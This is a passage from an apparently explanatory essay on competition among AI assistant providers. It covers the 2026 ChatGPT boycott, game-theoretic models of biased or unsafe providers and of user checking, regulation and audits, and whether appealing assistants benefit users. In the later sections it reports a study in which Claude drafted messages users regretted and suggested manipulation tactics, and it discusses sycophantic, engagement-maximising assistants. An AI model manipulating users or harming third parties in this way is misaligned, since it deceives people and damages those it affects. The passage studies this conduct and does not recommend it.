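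The effect faded but didn't vanish within weeks. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Part of that increase reflects growth, since an app with more users will have more people remove it. ChatGPT still reached a billion monthly app users faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). But its market share had slipped to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026).

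Claude kept its gains, but not all of them came from the dispute. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes card data from the firm Indagari that show about 75% more paying consumers in June than in January. Consumer spending on Claude had already started rising around the end of 2025. Claude ranked 124th among apps in Apple's US ranking on January 28 and had climbed roughly 100 places by February 22, the week before the contract ended. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credits new products and viral marketing.

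People who already paid for both assistants offer a more direct comparison because they knew both products well. The data company YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude, about five times the 5.0% who had kept only ChatGPT. Most still paid for both. As with the card data, the reasons for these choices are unknown.

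### Company politics and assistant behavior

The boycott was far more about OpenAI's politics than about ChatGPT's behavior. ChatGPT didn't become less accurate or honest when OpenAI signed the contract. MediaPost reports that QuitGPT had begun before that, partly over a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump. Its organizers also objected that US immigration authorities used a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. By June, the campaign was focusing on OpenAI's power and influence (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

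A company's politics might still reveal something about its products. Giving up a large contract is costly, so it could be an honest signal that Anthropic will keep to its principles even at a loss. But a company could also refuse for purely commercial reasons if it expected to attract enough subscribers by doing so. About 830,000 people paying $20 a month would make up the $200 million in a year. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this, and it risked more than one contract, since the Pentagon also declared it a supply chain risk. The refusal is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is committed to limits on military use, but little evidence of whether Claude gives sound medical advice.

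eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Sam Altman responded to the backlash by saying OpenAI had rushed the deal and by planning an amendment against domestic surveillance of US citizens. The speed of this response suggests that public pressure can affect a provider even when few of its users leave. However, the change concerned the terms of a government contract, not how ChatGPT treats its users.

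The Pentagon was also choosing among assistants, but it wanted looser safeguards, the opposite of what the boycotters wanted. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other providers. Anthropic had gained consumers by refusing to loosen its safeguards, but it lost a government customer for the same reason (see "Companies that choose assistants for other people").

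## What formal models say about competition between AI providers

Many users choose an assistant based on price, habit or a familiar name. Better labels and easier switching would help them very little if even ideal choosers ended up with biased assistants. Theorists have used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, to study what competition could achieve if users chose well.

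### Competing providers with different biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a user who has to make a decision without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI providers know something about those facts. Each provider cares what the user does, but its goals differ somewhat from hers. It might want her to buy a sponsor's product or vote for a particular party.

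Each provider first commits to how its AI will respond to anything the user might say, which represents training and releasing a model. The user observes these commitments, questions the AIs as well as she can, and takes the action that looks best. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria among the providers, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own commitment.

No single provider has to share the user's goals. The main condition is that the providers' biases roughly cancel out. Let *u* be the user's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, and let *U*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the providers' utilities. There must be weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *k*, such that

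*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *k*

stays within a small error *ε* of *u*, whatever the user does and whatever the facts turn out to be. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the sum. It is enough that suitable weights exist.

### Two medical AIs

One example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's goals are for patients to get better and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

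As an example with invented numbers, suppose each patient needs one of two drugs, A or B. Prescribing the right drug is worth 10 to the doctor, and prescribing the wrong one is worth 4. Each AI gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 8 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's utility | AI A's utility | AI B's utility | Average of the two AIs |
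|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| A | B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

AI A's utility is highest when every patient gets drug A, and AI B's is highest when every patient gets drug B. The average of their utilities is always 4 more than the doctor's, so weights of one half each and a constant of −4 satisfy the condition with no error. The biases cancel because one of the two companies makes a sale whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

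The doctor benefits from this only because the AIs compete. Suppose half of the patients need each drug, and the doctor relies on AI A, which recommends drug A for every patient. On average, the doctor gets 7, AI A gets 15 and AI B gets 7. If AI B offers honest recommendations, the doctor will switch to it and get 10, and AI B will get 14.

AI B might try to keep some of its bias by recommending drug B to a few patients who need drug A. Each of these patients would raise AI B's payoff by 2 but lower AI A's by 14, so AI A would have a strong reason to win the doctor back with honest advice. Once one AI is completely honest, the other can't gain by offering anything worse, because the doctor won't choose it.

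The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the user does clearly worse than she would with an honest AI, switching to honest advice would raise the weighted sum of the providers' utilities. At least one provider must then gain from offering honest advice, so the situation can't be an equilibrium.

This model differs from a biological market in that a provider gains from the user's decision whether or not she chose its AI, whereas a cleaner fish gets a meal only from a client it serves. Drug A's maker profits from every prescription for drug A, even one that AI B recommended. The providers want the doctor to use their AIs only because that lets them influence what she prescribes. Real providers also earn subscription fees, which gives them another reason to compete for users.

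### Three results

Collina and colleagues prove three results about how well the user does in equilibrium. Each result compares her outcome with the one she would get from a single, perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals exactly match hers.

In the result closest to how people use assistants, the user evaluates how well she would do with each provider and then relies on the best one, as a company might when it signs a contract after a trial period. In every equilibrium, her average utility is at most 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. This result requires no further assumptions about what she or the AIs know.

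The same guarantee holds if she consults all the AIs before each decision, but only if a perfectly aligned AI could also tell her enough to identify her best action. The proof relies on this condition because it means she will make the same decision whichever provider gives her the information.

In the third result, an aligned AI only has to help her estimate roughly how good each action is, but she has to follow a fixed strategy. She honestly reports her current estimates in every round of conversation, and at the end she chooses better-looking actions more often, but not always. Her information and the AIs' information must also be substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

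This third guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. If the user has two possible actions and utilities run from 0 to 1, the formulas ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth nine times out of ten only after about 60 trillion rounds. That is a worst case, and real conversations could reach this accuracy far sooner, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

Collina and colleagues also show that consulting several biased sources isn't enough to guarantee better decisions if the sources ignore each other. In their example, a judge thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, the defense attorney always wants an acquittal, and each plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge already leans toward conviction. The defense attorney calls every innocent defendant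 innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share at which the judge will still acquit. The judge then decides correctly two-thirds of the time, no better than convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took account of the defense would have a reason to expose its false claims.

### How well biases cancel

Collina and colleagues checked the selection result by computing equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six providers. Each provider began with the advice it would give without competitors, and the user picked the best. The rejected providers then took turns making new offers that both they and the user preferred, until none could find such an offer. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user.

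The simulated user always got at least the minimum the theorem guarantees, and usually more. Adding a second provider brought a significant improvement in most of the markets, so competition can be useful even with few companies. But the simulated user could evaluate every offer perfectly, so these results don't show how well real users would do.

Separate experiments tested whether biases tend to cancel. In one, a language model stood in for the user, rating 1,000 ethical scenarios in the role of an ordinary person relying on intuition. The "providers" were 100 reworded versions of the same instructions. The best weighted combination of them had about 52% less error than the best single one. In a similar test with movies, which used real people's ratings, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average of the movie "providers" did worse than the best single one, so their biases canceled only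 with carefully chosen weights.

These tests are some evidence that a market can satisfy the condition even when none of its members is well aligned. But they used differently worded prompts, which are a poor substitute for companies with different commercial interests.

Biases could also average out across enough providers if each one tried to build an AI that shares the user's goals and their errors were random and independent. For a decision with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, the paper's formula calls for 415 providers to ensure an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies train the leading assistants. They use similar data and methods, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

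### Hidden quality and shared biases

In the medical example, AI B's honest offer succeeded because the doctor could see that it was better. If the doctor never found out how patients would have done on the other drug, AI B would gain no customers by being honest, and AI A could keep recommending drug A to everyone. The selection theorem therefore assumes the second premise, that users can tell good providers from bad. Buyers in Erlei's experiments often couldn't (see "What users can and cannot tell about an assistant").

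The user also has to get the same AI she evaluated. Collina and colleagues justify the assumption that providers commit by noting that a model's weights stay fixed after training. They accept that this assumption may become less realistic as AI systems change more over time. It already fits poorly when a provider replaces the model behind a product name.

The guarantee fails in a different way if all the providers have the same bias. Collina and colleagues don't discuss the time people spend with AI, but their condition can be applied to it. Suppose every provider gains an amount *g* from each extra hour of use, beyond what the hour is worth to the user. Any weighted average of the providers' utilities then includes *g* times the number of hours, because averaging positive numbers can't produce zero. Subtracting a constant can't remove this term, because the number of hours depends on what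 the user does.

If her use can vary by *T* hours, the best constant still leaves an error of *gT*/2, which weakens the guarantee by *gT*. The most she could lose with a single provider that had the same bias is also *gT*, so the theorem does not guarantee her any benefit from competition.

This doesn't prove that competition would fail. A provider that earns money only from its own users could attract some users with an assistant that takes up less of their time, if they noticed the difference and preferred it. Providers' interests may also differ, since a company with flat-rate subscriptions pays for the computing power used by every extra message. Training could create other shared biases, for instance if every provider trained its assistant to please similar simulated audiences (see "Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement").

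### Many users and personalized models

The first paper's model has either one user or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to users with different goals. It compares providers that can tailor their AI to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

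The condition on biases now has two parts. First, each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. Second, each user's utility must be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the providers' terms for her action, plus a constant. If both parts hold and providers can personalize, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

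However, the aligned AI in this comparison uses only information that all the relevant providers have. If one provider knows more than the others, the theorem doesn't guarantee that that provider will share its extra knowledge.

When everyone gets the same model, this guarantee can fail completely. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two providers know which of 20 sites has oil. Each of two drilling companies can drill at one site or stay home. Finding oil is worth 10 to a company, staying home 1 and drilling at the wrong site 0. Without help, a company stays home, because a random guess is worth only 0.5 on average.

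Provider 1 gains 1 if company 1 finds oil, and 2 if company 2 stays home. Provider 2's interests are the reverse. If the providers can personalize, each has to decide whether to tell its favored company where the oil is. Provider 1's payoffs are:

| | Provider 2 says nothing | Provider 2 tells company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 says nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Provider 1 tells company 1 | 3 | 1 |

Provider 1 does better by telling company 1, whatever provider 2 does, and the same is true of provider 2 and company 2. So both companies find the oil, and each provider gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Noë and Hammerstein's shadowbirds grew long tails because of the same dilemma, and the choosers benefit in both cases.

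If each provider has only one model for everyone, it can't reveal the site to one company without revealing it to the other. Provider 1 would then get a payoff of 1 for revealing the site and 2 for keeping quiet. If both providers keep quiet, neither has a reason to change, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 10.

Collina and colleagues also give a stronger condition under which a shared model can work. Each provider's utility must be roughly a non-negative weighted sum of the users' own utilities, so that the provider wants all of them to do well, even if it cares about some more than others. If the providers can also reveal everything they know, every user again gets close to what an aligned AI would give her. But a single new user with unusual goals can break this guarantee for the existing users, which doesn't happen with personalized models.

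The researchers tested both conditions on American opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of models matched each group's opinions better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Among groups divided by political ideology, the "very conservative" group was the hardest to match. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. The language models weren't competing for these people, so the test shows only how varied the models' opinions were.

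Personalization helps in this theory because each user can evaluate the version she gets. If she can't, personalization could make matters worse. A tester such as Which? sees only the answers its own accounts receive, which may differ from what a user with years of stored history gets. A provider that knows a user well may also know which mistakes she is unlikely to notice.

### Trust as checking less often

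In both papers, users learn how good each provider is without effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that checking takes effort. It defines trust as checking less often, so a user who verifies every answer doesn't trust the assistant much, however often she uses it.

In their model, a user and a provider can interact for *r* rounds. The provider earns *b* in each round in which the user adopts its AI. Making the AI safe costs the provider an extra *c* per round. An outside institution charges the provider a penalty *v* for each round in which the user adopts an unsafe AI. Each check costs the user *m*.

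The table shows the five user strategies, with average payoffs per round for the values used in most of the paper's simulations. There are ten rounds, and each round of use is worth 4 to the user if the AI is safe and −0.8 if it is unsafe.

| User's strategy | With a safe provider | With an unsafe provider |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat: check every round, and stop using AI that proves unsafe | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − *m* |
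| Trusting: as tit-for-tat, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475*m* | −0.08 − *m* |
| Distrusting: as tit-for-tat, but check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − 0.475*m* |

If users always adopt, a safe provider earns *b* − *c* per round and an unsafe one earns *b* − *v*. A provider therefore earns more by being safe only if the penalty *v* is larger than the cost of safety *c*. Users who never check add no incentive for providers to be safe.

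If users check, an unsafe provider loses them after the first round and averages (*b* − *v*)/*r* per round. With *b* = 4, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 10, a safe provider earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one averages 0.4 even with no penalty. Bashir and colleagues write that longer relationships require larger penalties, but by their formula they require smaller ones, because an unsafe provider loses more business the longer the relationship would have lasted.

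Only some users need to check. Suppose the penalty is only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety, and users are a mixture of those who always adopt and those who play tit-for-tat. Providers then do better by being safe as long as about 11% of users check. These users protect all the others, but when every provider is safe, someone who always checks gets 4 − *m* while someone who never checks gets 4. As people notice this, fewer of them check, until providers can profit from unsafe AI again.

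### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues assume that users and providers tend to copy whichever strategies are doing better. They find three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI, and providers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI harms its users.
- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still better than none and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
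- Everybody uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

If unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is large enough, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and which one results depends on where the market starts. A market with very little trust may stay that way, because a provider earns nothing from making its AI safe if nobody will use it.

In simulations where the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, the outcome depended heavily on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, users kept checking and providers became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, an eighth of the benefit of safe AI, the market went through cycles in which users checked less, providers exploited them, and checking became common again. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, providers became unsafe, and people eventually stopped using AI.

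Safe behavior persisted at higher checking costs when users and providers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Because users occasionally experimented, some were always checking. In the runs with the most experimentation, 56% of providers were still safe when a check cost 2, half of what safe AI was worth to the user.

A user in the model can stop using AI but can't switch to a competing provider, so the model describes partner control with the option to leave. Adding a safe rival would probably make checking more worthwhile, because a user who caught an unsafe provider could switch and keep the benefits of AI. But the model also includes the optimistic assumption that a check always reveals the truth.

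### Regulators and journalists

Users can't impose fines, so the penalty has to come from an institution with its own interests. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) had earlier modeled regulators who can either enforce the rules or save themselves the expense. These regulators are meant to include private audit firms as well as government agencies.

In the basic version of the model, regulators earn money whenever people use AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Careful regulators have higher costs and no extra income, so careless ones always do better. Harsher penalties for unsafe providers make no difference, because nobody enforces them.

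Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe providers works only for a time. Once providers become safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they relax, which makes it profitable to be unsafe again. In some simulations this cycle never ended.

The more successful solution was to let users see the regulators' reputations. Some users then adopted AI only if its regulator had a good record, so careless regulators lost income. In the simulations, a regulator earned 4 from each user who adopted AI. If careful regulation costs 0.5 and providers are already safe, being careful pays once an eighth of users choose this way. If it costs 5, it never pays. Alalawi and colleagues found that safe AI could become established at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

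Users in this model are discerning about regulators, but they don't choose between AI systems. Alalawi and colleagues mention that future models could include this choice.

Most people also have no direct way to judge a regulator. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore added commentators, such as journalists, whose recommendations users can follow. A commentator can investigate first or simply guess. Investigating costs *i* and always leads to a correct recommendation, while a guess is wrong with probability *p*. Being right earns the commentator a reputational benefit *R*, and being wrong costs *L*. When users follow the recommendations, investigating pays only if

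*i* < *p* × (*R* + *L*).

If guesses are wrong a fifth of the time, and *R* and *L* are both 1, an investigation has to cost less than 0.4 to be worthwhile. When nearly all AI is safe, a commentator who recommends everything will rarely be wrong, so careful investigation may be least rewarding in the markets where people have become most trusting.

Commentators can investigate either providers or regulators, and the payoffs suggest that investigating providers does more to replace regulation. Users who know which providers are unsafe avoid them, so safety is profitable without a fine whenever a provider earns more from a user than safety costs. If users know only which regulators are careful, an unsafe provider under a careful regulator can still attract users, so the fine again has to be larger than the cost of safety. A safe provider under a careless regulator also loses its users.

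Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as soft regulation if good investigations are affordable and bring enough reward. As with regulators, the result depends on whether investigators gain from doing their work well.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and some American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

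In Bashir and colleagues' terms, a published audit could make checking much easier, since thousands of customers could read one report instead of investigating for themselves. A confidential audit wouldn't do this, although it might still lead a company to fix problems. The accord does less to provide a penalty. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them may face little more than bad publicity, which would deter it only if the publicity cost it more than the safety work would have.

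Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient, because the companies hire them and an auditor who is too strict could lose the contract. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, careful regulators do well only because users refuse to trust AI overseen by careless ones. Thorough auditors could do well in a similar way if large customers learned who they were and avoided providers that used other auditors.

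Audits of this kind would also cover only part of what users need to know. A review of internal controls can establish whether a company tests its models and follows its own safety rules, but the doctor in Collina and colleagues' example needs to know whether the AI's recommendations favor one company's drug. An auditor could test for this by giving the AI the same cases with the drugs' makers swapped, but only if the audit's scope includes the assistant's advice.

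## The difference between what choosers prefer and what is good for them

The simulated users in Collina and colleagues' markets could evaluate every AI perfectly, so they always picked the one that left them best off. Real people pick the assistant that appeals to them most, which may not be the one that helps them most. Premise 4 is that what appeals to users usually benefits them too.

### Selection acts on appeal

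An assistant's appeal is how strongly it attracts users, and its benefit is how much it improves their lives. Suppose an assistant's growth factor *w* depends only on its appeal:

*w* = 1 + *b* × appeal

Here appeal is relative to the average assistant, and the positive number *b* is how strongly users respond to it. The covariance between growth and benefit, which is the selection term in the Price equation, is then

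Cov(*w*, benefit) = *b* × Cov(appeal, benefit).

Users' choices raise the average benefit of assistants if the more appealing ones also tend to be more beneficial, and lower it if they tend to be less beneficial.

In this invented example, three assistants start with equal shares of use and *b* is 0.2. The last three columns show different ways benefit could relate to appeal.

| Assistant | Appeal | Growth factor | Benefit rises with appeal | Benefit unrelated to appeal | Benefit falls with appeal |
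|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average at start | | | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average at end | | | 5.4 | 5 | 4.6 |

Users behave the same way in all three cases, so nobody could tell from market shares alone whether users were becoming better off.

Users' choices can favor more beneficial assistants even if users aren't especially good judges. Suppose an assistant's appeal is the sum of its benefit and its charm, where charm is everything that attracts users without helping them. If charm and benefit are unrelated, Cov(appeal, benefit) equals the variance of benefit, which is positive whenever assistants differ in how much they help. It becomes negative only if more charming assistants tend to be much less beneficial, for example because they please users by withholding criticism they need (see "Sycophancy as a trait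 that users select"). But a point of charm attracts as many users as a point of benefit, so a provider has reason to add whichever costs less.

### Why animals' preferences often track benefit

A client fish also chooses by what it likes, and it can't foresee how its choice will affect its number of offspring. But natural selection acts on choosers as well as on their partners. A client that enjoyed being bitten would lose more mucus and leave fewer offspring to inherit that preference.

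*The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) simulated this kind of correction in mate choice. Males grew ornaments and gave their offspring only genes. The more males a female compared, the fewer young she had. Some ornaments depended on a male's quality, meaning his ability to acquire and use resources, while others were arbitrary. Females largely stopped searching for arbitrary ornaments once comparing males even slightly reduced the number of young they had. When ornaments reflected quality, they kept searching at reductions about 100 times as large.

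When both kinds of ornament evolved together, however, the arbitrary ones could "piggyback" on the search. Females were already comparing males for quality, so favoring a meaningless trait as well took no extra effort. Something similar could happen with assistants. A programmer who compares several to find one that writes working code will also notice which is the most charming, even though charm alone might not have been worth the search.

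### Sensory exploitation

Biologists call it sensory exploitation when a display triggers a response that evolved for another purpose. The water mite *Neumania papillator* hunts by holding out its front legs and grabbing at small crustaceans when it feels their vibrations in the water. A courting male trembles his legs near a female, and she often turns and grabs him as if he were prey. This doesn't hurt him, and it probably helps him place his sperm packets in front of her. Heather Proctor reasoned that if males were imitating prey, hungry females should respond more than well-fed ones, and they did. The female's response helps her catch food, but it doesn't help her judge whether the male would make a good mate.

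Choosers can evolve a defense against deceptive signals. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) describes splitfins, a family of fish in which males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva. Females distracted by the bands caught less real prey, so females evolved to respond only to a stronger stimulus, and males evolved more exaggerated bands. Eventually the females stopped treating the band as food. They now seem to use it as an honest signal for judging males, because growing one is physically demanding.

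Female sea lampreys use a second cue to tell males from larvae. Males attract them with a chemical that larvae also release. Larvae release even more of another chemical, and females that are ready to spawn avoid the combination. Females still migrating upstream didn't make this distinction when Fissette and colleagues offered them synthetic mixtures of the two chemicals. A defense can therefore apply in one setting while the original response persists in another.

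People probably respond to warmth, attention and confident speech because in other people these often accompany goodwill or knowledge. An assistant can produce all three whether or not its advice is good. Users might learn to discount an assistant's warmth while still responding to a friend's, but, like the lampreys, they would need another cue to tell good advice from an imitation.

### Fisher's runaway process

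Choosers can also come to prefer what isn't good for them without being deceived. Ronald Fisher described this process in 1930, and *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) explains the genetics. Suppose some females prefer males with long tails. Their offspring tend to inherit both their mothers' preference and their fathers' long tails, so long-tailed males are more likely than others to carry the gene for the preference. A female who picks a long-tailed male therefore tends to favor copies of her own preference gene. The tail and the preference can spread together even if long tails make males more likely to die young.

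In one of their simulations, two copies of the gene for the trait reduced a male's chance of survival by 20%. Females with two copies of the preference gene were three times as likely to mate with such a male as with one that lacked the trait. Both trait and preference spread when the preference gene started at a frequency of 25%, but both declined when it started at 15%. Only the starting frequency differed between the two cases, so the trait was equally harmful in both.

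*Darwin Versus Wallace* explains that runaway eventually stops because the growing ornament reduces its bearer's survival. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that runaway is less likely, but still possible, when selection also acts directly on the preference.

Assistants have no genes that could become linked to their users' tastes, but *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* models how social surroundings and flexible choice can start runaway selection without such a link. With assistants, a similar process could work through habit. If people who use an agreeable assistant come to find frank ones rude, they will rate agreeable answers higher, and a provider that trains on those ratings will make the next model more agreeable still. This is a conjecture that depends on assistants changing people's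 tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies AI systems that can influence the preferences they are supposed to serve.

### What corrects people's taste in assistants?

Evolution is too slow to correct people's preferences about AI. A human generation takes 25 years or more, while providers release new models several times a year. People have to learn instead from their own experience, other people's experience, or the work of testers and journalists. They can learn this way only if someone notices a harm and connects it with the assistant.

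Users can approve of a conversation well before they regret it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

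Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some users who sent messages Claude had drafted for them later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Appeal and benefit may therefore have been negatively related in these conversations, but they could still be positively related across all conversations, most of which had no such problem. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. The problem was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where people often can't check advice quickly. Among rated conversations, it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reasons are unclear, and the people giving ratings may have changed, but these data show no sign that users were learning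 to avoid such conversations.

### Four standards of benefit

Whether an assistant benefits someone depends on the standard one uses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, compares several possible goals for AI, including the preferences people reveal through their behavior, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, and their well-being. Four standards are useful for judging choices among assistants:

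- what a person picks now
- what the person would pick on reflection
- what improves the person's life
- what is good for others affected

Clicks, ratings and subscriptions measure what people pick now. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes uses of human feedback that treat a deep moral commitment the same as a superficial preference. Such data are still informative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target.

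The other standards have gaps too. Reflection can correct a choice made out of ignorance, but Gabriel notes that a fully informed person can still want to harm themselves or someone else. Well-being includes health, education, relationships and autonomy, but an action such as theft can serve a person's interests without being right.

A student who asks an assistant to write an essay gets what they want now. On reflection, they might prefer comments on their own draft, though they might not if the course is a formality and they need the time for something else. Whether the essay harms them depends on which skill they fail to practice. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't always make people less able to live by their values, and give the example of people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. But a nursing student who never learns to calculate doses will be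 worse at the job and could harm patients.

An assistant may do well by every standard for a grieving person who wants company at three in the morning, because it is available when friends are asleep and the conversation may help. The standards could diverge over several months if these conversations replace contact with other people. The person might not notice, because preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. Someone used to an assistant's company could sincerely report that it is enough, and they might be right.

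The fourth standard matters most when a user wants help deceiving someone. Suppose a man wants a convincing story to hide his gambling debts from his wife until she has signed a loan. He might still want it after careful reflection, and it might even leave him better off, but it would harm her. Collina and colleagues' theorems measure a market only by how well it serves the user's own goals, so the best market by that measure would give this man an assistant that helps him deceive his wife. An assistant can't refuse to help with all deception, though, because some of it is harmless, such as keeping a surprise party secret.

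User choice gives providers little reason to protect third parties. People who choose badly for themselves bear at least some of the harm and may learn from it, but they may never notice harm to others. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which the assistant scripted users' romantic messages word for word and suggested manipulation tactics. The people who received those messages hadn't chosen the assistant, so they couldn't put pressure on its provider by leaving.

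### Why usage data can mislead a well-meaning designer

Even a provider that cared only about its users could mistake what they pick now for what they would pick on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a provider to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, although the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

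Their model treats a person looking through posts or videos as having an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. With probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item grabs the impulsive self and the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful self is still interested with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Every item also takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.

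The thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive self adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. The average session length *T* and the average net benefit *S* are therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Version | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
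|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A designer who sees sessions lengthen from five items to eight can't tell whether users' net benefit has risen by 3 or fallen by 3. If moreishness is the cause and the designer keeps adding it, sessions grow to ten items and the net benefit falls to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey". But a moderate amount of moreishness can leave users better off if content that appeals to the impulsive self is also more valuable to the thoughtful self.

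Long sessions can be a bad sign even for someone with no impulsive self. Suppose an assistant settles a question in two messages worth 4 each, for a net benefit of 6 after subtracting 1 per message. A version that stretches the answer over ten messages worth 1.2 each provides a net benefit of only 2, but looks five times as engaging if engagement is measured by message count.

In this model, being able to leave gives users some protection. If a better alternative raises *W* from 1 to 1.3, the net benefit of the version with *p* = 0.75 falls to −0.4, so its users leave. The version that is interesting for longer still has a net benefit of 5.6, so its users stay. But this protection assumes that users correctly predict how much time they will waste. Someone who underestimates it could keep coming back even though their net benefit is negative.

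Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that designers ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answers with the time they spent. They also suggest checking how many people return, since longer sessions among a shrinking number of users can be a sign of moreish content. A third test they suggest is to insert a break, after which people who are still interested will continue and many of those who were just hooked will leave. Surveys produce far less data than usage records, but even a small survey can show whether longer sessions are a good guide to satisfaction (see "Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement").

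### Is it paternalistic to override people's choices?

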